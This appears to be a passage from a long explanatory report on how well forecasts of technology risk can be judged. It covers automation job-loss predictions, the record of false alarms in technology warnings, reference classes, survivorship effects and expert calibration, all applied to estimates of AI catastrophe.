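*Futurism's Track Record*, based on its author's reading of many old predictions, argues that conventional opinion almost always underestimates what will become technically possible, while futurists judge this better but expect it too soon. It describes both as poor at predicting the long-term social effects. These are one person's impressions, but they fit Kurzweil's record and the solar forecasts reasonably well.

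### Events with no precedent

The forecasters in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. This is a closer comparison for an AI catastrophe than the forecasts about borders, because the event had not happened for over 50 years and most people agreed that it would be terrible. On average, specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%.

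Nobody used a nuclear weapon in those 25 years, so the specialists scored better. But that outcome had a probability of 89% under their forecast and 82% under the other, so it is weak evidence for either. Even if the real risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear attack in the whole period. Survival to 2100 would likewise be weak evidence for either forecast of AI risk.

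If a nuclear attack had happened, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this follows logically, because a disaster always does the most damage to the scores of those who thought it least likely. Superforecasters thought an AI disaster less likely than others did, so they would score worst if one happened.

Knowing which group was better at short horizons did not help with longer ones either, because the specialists and the others gave almost the same chance of a nuclear attack within 50 years (29% and 30%) and within 100 (40% and 42%). On AI, the groups do disagree about the long run, but there is no record like the nuclear specialists' to help choose between them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the field has no resolved forecasts for calibrating predictions of artificial general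 intelligence.

Someone judging in 1997 whether Pakistan would declare itself a nuclear power could look at other countries that had built bombs, and at Pakistan's own programme. Forecasters of AI's abilities can similarly look at trends in computing power and test scores that have lasted for years. A ten-year forecast of what AI will be able to do therefore deserves some weight, though probably with a wide margin of error. Forecasting human extinction from AI also requires predicting how companies, governments and the AI systems themselves will behave, and nobody has a tested record of predicting anything like that. The history of long-range forecasting gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk to the experts', or the reverse.

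## Have forecasts of job losses from automation come true?

The best-known forecast of job losses from automation has not come true so far, at least as most people understood it. In 2013 two Oxford academics, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk from computers over "perhaps a decade or two". Thirteen years later, the United States has millions more jobs. This forecast is easier to check than most long-range ones because the government counts the workers in each occupation every year.

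### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used a US government database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. They worked in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations that they felt sure about. They labelled each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
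2. They took nine ratings from the database, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. These stood for three things that computers did badly: handling objects in cluttered places, being creative and dealing with people.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the ratings. It then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
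4. They called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was at least 0.7, and added up the jobs in those occupations.

The classifier reproduced the labels well, scoring almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect when it was trained on half of the 70 occupations and tested on the other half. But this shows only that the labels were consistent, because the classifier would have reproduced the researchers' mistake if they had overestimated what computers could do. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that the researchers labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the official job description includes interpreting records and giving advice.

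The threshold of 0.7 was also arbitrary. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk with other thresholds:

| Threshold | Share of US jobs at "high risk" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

They left out self-employed people, which is probably why they got 48% with a cutoff of 0.7. Frey and Osborne could have reported "a third of jobs" or "two-thirds of jobs" from the same probabilities by choosing a different cutoff.

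### What the 47% meant, and what people heard

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They estimated what technology could do. They didn't try to predict wages, regulation or public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer buys a machine, and they ignored any new jobs. But they were less careful elsewhere, writing that occupations with a high probability of automation were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which gave readers some reason to expect mass job losses.

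In an article for general readers, Coelli and Borland trace most headlines about massive job losses to this one study. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that counts jobs, published an article in 2022 describing the study as a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47% over 20 years. According to the New Statesman, one of the chief architects of Finland's basic income experiment also cited the study. Seven years after publication, Frey still defended it as "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

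### Why other researchers got 9% or 14%

Arntz and colleagues (2017) estimated that 9% of US jobs were at risk of automation, according to Coelli and Borland. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, later estimated 14% across its members, and the New Statesman gives the OECD's US figure as 10%.

Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of treating everyone in an occupation as the same. A computer that can replace a bookkeeper who enters figures all day can't necessarily replace one who mostly talks to clients. The researchers used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation, and then gave each worker a new probability based on that estimate.

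Coelli and Borland think the drop from 47% to 9% mainly reflects a weakness in the data, rather than tasks that protect most of the jobs in the 47% from automation. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad groups of occupations, so the data didn't distinguish well between the safer and riskier occupations within each group.

Coarser data can greatly reduce the share of jobs rated at high risk, even if the average estimated risk stays the same. Suppose machines could fully take over five jobs out of ten. A model with detailed data might give those five a 95% probability of automation and the others 5%, which puts half of the jobs above the 70% threshold for high risk. A model with coarser data might give the first five 60% and the others 40%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the second model puts no jobs at high risk. The 9% estimate is therefore a good reason to distrust the 47%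 estimate, but it isn't obviously more accurate.

### What happened to the occupations at risk

The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. Employment in them grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% growth for all jobs. The list of occupations wasn't Frey and Osborne's own ranking, and half of the period was before their paper came out.

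Other researchers have tested the ranking of occupations by risk. The fairest test is whether the riskier occupations grew more slowly than the others, because employment usually grows with the population, so an occupation can lose work to machines and still add jobs.

Employment grew slightly more slowly in occupations rated at high risk of automation, but the difference could be due to chance. Coelli and Borland found that it grew by about 7.4% in these occupations between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9% in others. The relationship was clearer when they used the full range of automation probabilities instead of comparing two groups, but it explained only about 2% of the variation in growth. It mostly disappeared when they accounted for an older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1%, while the other broad groups grew by 11% or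 12%.

In *Will AI replace your job?*, Wynne and Derr found no correlation between an occupation's predicted risk and how much its growth slowed between 2003–13 and 2013–23. Comparing the two decades is useful because some of the riskier occupations were already declining before 2013, but the financial crisis fell in the first decade and may have hidden a modest effect. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank, found a correlation of only 0.26 between risk and job losses up to the end of 2021. Employment grew by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, whom it lists as the most at risk, and shrank by 8.9% among recreational therapists, whom it lists as the safest.

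The most recent test is a little more favorable to Frey and Osborne. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared employment in 70 occupations in 2019 and 2024. On average, employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the medium-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. But these averages appear to give small occupations the same weight as large ones. Employment of fashion and other models, who were rated high-risk, grew by 131%, and leaving them out would double the average fall in the high-risk group to about 6%. The pandemic also disrupted employment during these years, and the 70 occupations were not a random sample.

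The following table puts Frey and Osborne's probabilities next to the changes in employment that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Broady and colleagues report:

| Occupation | Probability of automation | Change 2008–18 | Change 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% | −51% |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | 93% | +1% | +28% |
| Personal financial advisers | 58% | +30% | +29% |
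| Customer service representatives | 55% | +32% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +49% | −9% |
| Journalists and news analysts | 7% | −28% | −6% |

Telemarketing employment halved twice, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the earlier declines mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls. Frey and Osborne may have been right that the jobs would disappear but wrong about why. Journalism shrank although they considered it safe, and the Bureau blames the internet and social media for drawing away readers and advertising.

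Interpreters and customer service representatives show that fears of job losses can be dismissed too early. Both occupations were booming in 2018 after ten years of growth, and someone checking then might have called the fears about them foolish. But the growth didn't last another five years, and both have since declined. We can't tell from these figures how much of the decline is due to AI.

Some occupations do lose a large share of their jobs. Between 1999 and 2018, employment fell by more than 45% in about 80 US occupations, including typists, telephone operators and sewing machine operators. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but that was only 3.8% of all jobs in 1999. For 47% of jobs to disappear in 20 years, the losses would have to be more than ten times as large.

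### From exposure to job loss

Many exaggerated claims about AI and jobs take a figure for one of the following and report it as another:

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Exposure | AI could help with, or do, some of a job's tasks |
| Technical feasibility | Machines could do all of the job's tasks |
| Adoption | Employers or workers actually use the machines |
| Net job loss | Fewer people have jobs, after counting new jobs and extra demand |

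An invented example shows how much exposure to AI can differ from job losses. Suppose 1,000 people work in an industry, and AI could halve the time they spend on 40% of their work, saving 20% of their time overall. If the employers of half the workers adopt it, the industry needs 10% less labour, or 900 people, for the same output. If lower prices then raise demand by 15%, it needs 1,035 people, 3.5% more than at the start, even though 40% of the work is exposed to AI.

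In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate that current AI models could save workers substantial time on at least half of their tasks in 46.6% of US occupations. This figure is almost identical to Frey and Osborne's, but it measures exposure to AI rather than the technical feasibility of automation. It is a share of occupations, not of jobs, and saving workers time is very different from replacing them. Wan and colleagues say explicitly that exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor more displacement.

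They also found that people made little use of Anthropic's Claude for 79% of the tasks with substantial predicted time savings. The gap between predicted savings and actual use may be smaller than this suggests, because people could be using other chatbots and because the estimates of time saved come from AI models playing the part of workers. Apart from the limits of chatbots, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles to saving more time were privacy rules and companies' private computer systems.

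Even estimates of a job's exposure to AI depend on whether researchers count tasks or working time. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of massage therapists. By one widely used method, AI could help with 44% of their tasks, such as keeping records and planning treatments. But those tasks take up only 16% of their working time, because they spend most of it giving massages. Counting time instead of tasks changed 11 of the 25 occupations on the list of the most exposed.

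### Generative AI and young workers

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has reversed much of the order in which Frey and Osborne expected jobs to be automated. They predicted that most workers in transport, offices and factories would be replaced first, and that creative and social work would be safe for decades. They gave making a subtle joke as an example of a task that is hard to automate, but in a 2024 study cited by Broady and colleagues, people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes by humans. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for writers and authors at only 4% in 2013, but this work is now among the most suitable for AI assistance.

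The method may partly explain the errors. Frey and Osborne wrote that robots were bad at handling objects, but Coelli and Borland found that their classifier tended to give higher probabilities of automation to occupations requiring more manual dexterity. For example, it gave roofers a probability of 90%, but the number of roofers rose by 5% between 2019 and 2024. According to Fortune (2023), Frey and Osborne have since revisited their paper to ask whether they had underestimated the near-term effects of automation.

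Employment in the jobs most exposed to generative AI has so far shown no sign of a general collapse. Broady and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2024 employment rose by 4% in 38 occupations whose tasks people often do successfully with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and fell by about 1% in 35 of the occupations least suited to it. They suggest that AI may have helped workers in the exposed jobs more than it replaced them.

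That reading is too generous, because ChatGPT only came out at the end of 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, employment grew by less than 2% in the exposed occupations and by nearly 6% in the least exposed ones. But many of the less exposed occupations were still recovering from the pandemic, so these two years of data can't settle whether AI slowed job growth.

The most worrying evidence is about people starting their careers. In a 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This gap between groups doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs, because employers might have hired fewer beginners without dismissing anyone.

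Remote work is a rival explanation. Most jobs that a chatbot can help with are done at a computer, and many can also be done from home. If employers find it harder to train beginners remotely, they may prefer experienced staff whether or not they use AI. Researchers who simply compared exposed and unexposed jobs would then attribute an effect of remote work to AI. To separate the two, they would need to compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in their exposure to AI.

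Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, which is also evidence against a broad crisis. But this is compatible with the Stanford result, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't unemployed. AI could be making some professions harder to enter without raising the unemployment rate much.

Announcements of layoffs are weaker evidence. Broady and colleagues cite figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that US employers announced about 300,000 job cuts in the first four months of 2026. That is less than 0.2% of US jobs, and the total includes cuts unrelated to AI and leaves out hiring. Some technology companies are also cutting staff to pay for data centres, so people can lose their jobs because of AI even if it can't do their work.

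### What forecasters and the public expect

In Pew's 2024 surveys, the public expected more job losses than AI experts did. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected AI to assist with a smaller share of working hours by 2030 than experts did. These were different groups of experts, but the contrast suggests that the public and experts disagree less about how widely people will use AI than about how that use will affect jobs. Many people may assume that any work a machine does leaves less for humans, while experts may expect more demand or new kinds of jobs to make up for it.

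Official forecasts don't show large losses. Before the pandemic, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that total US employment would grow by 3.7% between 2019 and 2029, and that employment in its 27 supposedly vulnerable occupations would grow by 1.6%. Wynne and Derr found that the Bureau's later projections, for 2022 to 2032, are only weakly related to how exposed each occupation is to AI. The Bureau assumes that technology will keep improving at its historical pace, so its projections are of little use for predicting what would happen if AI improved much faster.

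The Bureau's record is good on average but poor on the steepest declines. It expected the 27 occupations to grow by 7.8% between 2008 and 2018, very close to the actual 7.5%. For several of the occupations that shrank most, however, it was far too optimistic:

| Occupation | Projected change 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
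| Journalists and news analysts | −6% | −28% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | +8% | −21% |

AI probably caused little of this. The Bureau attributes most of the decline in programmers to companies moving work abroad, and the category doesn't include software developers, whose numbers grew. But the errors matter to anyone choosing a career, even though the forecast for the labour market as a whole was roughly right. A programmer who relied on the projection in 2008 would have expected a stable occupation, but two in five of its jobs disappeared.

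Economists and AI developers also disagree about how much AI will change the economy. Wan and colleagues contrast the predictions of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Acemoglu predicts that AI will add a total of roughly 0.9% to 1.6% to US GDP over a decade. Amodei thinks it could bring sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year, and even the lower rate would make the economy more than two and a half times as large in ten years. Both forecasts are about growth rather than jobs, and fast growth could come with more jobs or fewer. But if Amodei is right, the past effects of computers on employment will be a poor guide to the effects of AI.

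## How often were earlier warnings about technology false alarms?

Warnings about the dangers of technology have been right roughly as often as wrong, as far as anyone has counted. This contradicts a popular argument that fears about AI can be ignored because people have always feared new technology and have always been mistaken. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper about psychologists' research on technology, claims history has "repeatedly demonstrated" that early concerns prove exaggerated once a technology is in mass use. Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation would fit that pattern, but asbestos, which builders put in millions of homes, still kills people.

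### 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often say that excessive caution makes governments restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms.

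They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk didn't exist. They relied mainly on reviews by international bodies and national agencies, and sorted the cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
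| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

In the swine flu case, twelve US soldiers caught a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in a few recipients. The other false alarms were also American. Regulators required warning labels on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in humans, and they were slow to allow food irradiation. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize because of a crop disease. The disease returned but did far less damage than in 1970.

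Acting on a warning can be a good decision even if the warning turns out to be a false alarm. The swine flu programme had a budget of $135 million, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of the loss from a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of one was above about 3.5%.

Four in 88 understates how common false alarms were. It is very hard to show that something is harmless, so if a warning counts as a false alarm only when there is high confidence that it was wrong, few will be counted, however many there are. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, one warning in eight was false.

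Requiring government action also makes sense for judging regulators, but not for judging people's fears. The MMR scare is about as clear a false alarm as there is, but it isn't one of the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the share would rise to 15 out of 43, or 35%. (They probably weren't all false. One was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.)

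*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" on weak evidence. For example, Cox objected that the study treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. If he is right, the proportion of false alarms could be even higher.

The agency's own choice of cases leans the other way. Every case study in its first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, was about an ignored warning that proved right. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and found none of the replies suitable. *The perils of precaution*, a commentary from the Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group with its own political views, calls the second volume "highly political". The commentary also wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner left the MMR case undecided. But neither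 a collection of warnings that proved right nor a list of alleged false alarms can show how often warnings prove right.

Allan Mazur had a better sample for that purpose, 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected by 1977, when the facts about many of them were still unclear. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review from the publisher of Mazur's book, reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. That is a false-alarm rate of 42%, though with only 31 cases the underlying rate could be from about a quarter to three-fifths. Some verdicts are also debatable. Mazur judged a 1959 scare about weedkiller on cranberries to be a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner consider it undecided.

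Mazur found that valid warnings came more often from normal research at recognised scientific institutions than from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference. It isn't obvious how to apply this to AI, because many of the people who warn of extinction are scientists but are mostly giving opinions about the future, not reporting research results.

### When a warning works

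If people heed a warning, the disaster that would have proved it right may never happen. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, 50 of them true, and governments act on them all and prevent 45 of the 50 disasters. Five disasters still happen, and the other 95 warnings look like false alarms, although 45 of them were true.

The damage to the ozone layer shows that a warning can be confirmed even when governments act on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed two years later to cut CFC production, and the layer is slowly recovering. By 1994 a book had listed ozone destruction among overblown fears, which is why Hansen and Tickner included it in their 88 cases. They classed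 it as a real risk. We know the warning was right because scientists had measured the damage and worked out the chemistry before the cuts took effect.

The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people credit the repairs. Others point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less and also had few problems. This comparison is useful but imperfect, because some of these countries depended less on old software and all of them could use fixes made by international suppliers. The fault was real. A laboratory in Sheffield that missed it gave about 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The dispute is about how much worse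 things would have been without the repairs, which can't be tested.

Some failed warnings can't be defended by saying that people acted in time. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill millions in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice had greatly increased harvests, but this doesn't vindicate his warning, because plant breeders had started that work in the 1940s and Ehrlich had written that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

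The warning about asbestos was clearly right, and we know this because people ignored it for so long. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. Britain brought in dust controls for some factories in the 1930s, but didn't ban asbestos completely until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, still kills more than 2,000 people there each year. Warnings are easiest to prove right when nobody acts on them in time, so lists of foolish panics can include warnings that people heeded.

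Warnings about AI could easily end up as disputed as those about the year 2000 computer bug. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, some of the concerned participants had already lowered their estimates because governments were taking the risk more seriously. If governments impose safeguards and no catastrophe follows, people will disagree about whether the safeguards worked or there was never any danger. It would help if people warning about AI now said what they expect to happen with and without those safeguards.

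### Novels, radio and comic books

The best evidence that people panic over harmless technology comes from the history of media. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes fears of "reading addiction" when novels became popular in the 18th century. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring in restrictions on comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. Similar fears followed about television, video games and social media.

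Orben thinks these panics go through the same four stages:

1. The public becomes worried about a new technology, often because it seems to explain an existing social problem.
2. Politicians gain attention by taking up the issue, and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists have no general theory left over from the last panic, so they start again with the same basic questions.
4. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

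This account is weaker support for ignoring AI risk than it may seem. Orben mentions studies finding that television didn't make children more aggressive, but her argument doesn't depend on the old fears being false. She says that the evidence never calmed people and that society simply moved on. Some fears may have been partly right. She also chose technologies that had caused panics, so her examples can't show how often new technologies do harm.

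She writes mostly about how media affect young people. Her work bears directly on fears that chatbots will make teenagers dependent or less creative, and the example of Preston and the radio should probably make people a little less confident in those fears. But the worries about radio dramas didn't involve cyberattacks or human extinction, so the dramas' harmlessness is very little evidence about those risks from AI.

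Orben also doesn't recommend waiting for proof of harm. She cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it so heavily that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. But she considers it extreme to restrict technologies until somebody shows that they are safe, and concludes that policy may always have to be something of a gamble.

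### Which past cases resemble AI?

People who compare AI to the radio have already assumed that the two are alike. The base rate of false alarms depends on which past cases we count, and AI has something in common with several very different groups of them, which is known as the reference-class problem.

Laplace's rule, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), shows how much the choice matters. Here are three ways of using it to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction:

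| Reference class | Record | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Important inventions (say 1,000) | None caused human extinction | 0.1% |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | None of the three caused human extinction | 20% |
| Other human species that lived at the same time as ours (say four) | All four died out | 83% |

None of these numbers is a credible estimate. The 20% is high mainly because the class contains only three weapons, and the same rule would give 50% with no cases. The 83% depends on counting *Homo sapiens* as the cause of every extinction, although researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. It also leaves out the many other animals that have lived alongside us. About 80 of more than 5,500 known mammal species have died out in the past 500 years, so counting mammals instead gives about 1.5%. Two people who both think of AI as a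 more capable species could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 50.

How dangerous a technology appears also depends on which outcome is counted. Nuclear weapons killed more than 100,000 people in 1945 but have never come close to killing everyone, so they count as very dangerous if the question is about major harm events but safe if it is about extinction.

A sensible way to choose between reference classes is to ask which features of the past cases led to their outcomes. Novels were harmless partly because a book can't do anything by itself. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive but have no goals. Humans drove other species to extinction by outcompeting them for land and food, and those species had no part in designing us. So the choice depends on whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own, and whether people will be able to control them if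 they do. But the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project already disagreed about this. Reference classes are useful for making such assumptions visible, but we can't use them to determine which are right.

### A past that only survivors can see

No reference class of human technologies includes one that has wiped us out, which is reassuring. But nobody could have found a different record, because if an earlier technology had killed everyone, no one would be left to count it.

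This is an observation selection effect, meaning that what people can observe depends on their being there to observe it. *Observer selection effects*, from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of ancestry. The chance of any particular lineage surviving since the first simple cells is tiny, yet every living person has an unbroken line of ancestors going back that far. Someone who looked only at her own family tree might conclude that lineages never end.

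*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivorship bias makes us underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters when we judge it by how often they have happened. For example, if 500 of 1,000 planets with intelligent life have a gigantic eruption, and only 50 of those 500 have survivors, 550 inhabited planets remain. Only 9% of these have an eruption in their past, although 50% of the original planets had one, so anyone who judged the risk from the inhabited planets' histories would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

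If an eruption has a probability *P* and life survives it with a probability *Q*, the share of survivors who find one in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). The deadlier the event, the smaller that share, and the more the historical record understates the risk. This problem doesn't arise for disasters that nearly everyone survives, so the record is a better guide to major harm than to extinction. Near-extinctions can also leave traces. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that the Toba eruption, about 74,000 years ago, reduced humanity to around 1,000 people.

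Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that there is a bias, arguing that the comparison with survivorship bias is mistaken and that the reasoning behind it neglects a base rate. To see how survival can still be informative, suppose there are 100 safe planets, where life has a 1% chance of dying out, and 100 dangerous ones, where it has a 90% chance. We would expect life to survive on 99 of the safe planets and 10 of the dangerous ones. A survivor who knows nothing else should therefore be about 91% confident that her planet is a safe one, even though she couldn't have observed her own extinction.

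This dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids because our record with dangerous technology is short. If technology had carried a 0.1% risk of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 92% chance of surviving these 80 years. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 45%. So our survival doesn't rule out a substantial risk, whether or not there is a selection effect. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that avoids the selection effect, but the method works only for dangers unrelated to human technology.

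### Dread and rare causes of death

People also make mistakes about familiar risks. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues published experiments in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as diabetes and stroke. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many.

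Uncertainty alone would produce some of this, since people who keep their guesses near the middle of the range will guess too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones. But people also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones that killed as many, probably because a tornado is easier to remember than a death from asthma.

If extinction from AI is very unlikely, these results suggest that the public will overestimate it and underestimate less dramatic dangers. The American public's forecasts fit that pattern, since they are higher than the superforecasters' for extinction and lower for a major harm event. But Lichtenstein and colleagues could check their participants' answers against death statistics, and there are none for AI extinction, so we can't use the pattern as evidence that extinction is unlikely. People can also worry too little about dangers they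 haven't experienced, and nobody has been through an AI catastrophe. Many people, for example, don't insure against floods until they have been through one.

Paul Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, "Perception of Risk", explains why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. People feel the most dread about hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many people at once. Hazards also frighten people more when they are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they tended to want the government to regulate it. In one study Slovic described, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

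Human extinction from AI would score highly on both dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic's account therefore predicts a lot of worry and strong support for regulation even if people think the probability is low, which roughly matches the polls. It also predicts that people will become calmer as they get used to AI, but that hasn't happened so far. About half of Americans now use chatbots, yet the share who are more concerned than excited has barely changed since 2023. Some dread is rational, since it is reasonable to care more about a disaster that society might never recover from than about the same number of deaths spread over many years.

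Experts have an advantage when there are deaths to count. In Slovic's studies, their ratings of risk closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. AI experts have no such figures for catastrophe, and experts without good data have made serious mistakes in both directions. The 1975 Rasmussen report on US nuclear power put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor operates. Hansen and Tickner note that even this range did not account for human error. The accident happened four years later, and operators' mistakes made it much worse.

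In 1976, experts meeting President Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, partly because the outbreak fitted popular theories about when epidemics return. Small studies soon suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. British officials made the opposite mistake with BSE, or mad cow disease. Slides from the research centre CCCEP (2015) quote the public inquiry's finding that "dissident scientists tended to be treated with derision" while the government focused on reassuring people that beef was safe.

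AI researchers work with the technology every day, and on Slovic's account this familiarity should make it less frightening to them than to other people, whether or not it is safe.

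## How can a risk estimate be checked before the event?

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against outcomes, because one world is far too small a sample. Suppose we estimate a 10% chance of disaster in each of many similar, independent cases. If the estimate is right, the chance that *n* cases in a row pass safely is 0.9ⁿ. This drops below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, after 29 safe cases. Rejecting an estimate of 2% takes 149 safe cases, and rejecting the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction from AI takes 787.

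Waiting for more cases doesn't solve the problem. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers ten years, so 29 consecutive cases would take 290 years. The AI of the 2050s may also have little in common with today's, so the cases may not be comparable.

Aviation engineers face a similar problem. US rules require failures that would bring down an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer can test that directly, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and combine the results. Nobody has measured failure rates for the steps that might lead to an AI catastrophe. The methods below are substitutes for those measurements, and they are better at detecting a badly made estimate than at confirming a good one.

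### Weighting experts by their record

If experts disagree, one option is to test them on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, called the classical model. Scientists have used it since the 1990s to judge the danger from the volcano on Montserrat.

Each expert answers every question with three numbers: a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. Some are "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. With 20 seed questions, two imaginary experts might do as follows:

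| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 1 | 5 |

B is overconfident, since half of the answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. To score this, the analyst first calculates 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers in each band and *p* is the share that should be there. The result is 0 for A and 20.4 for B. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst looks up in a standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom). It is 1 for A and about 0.0001 for B.

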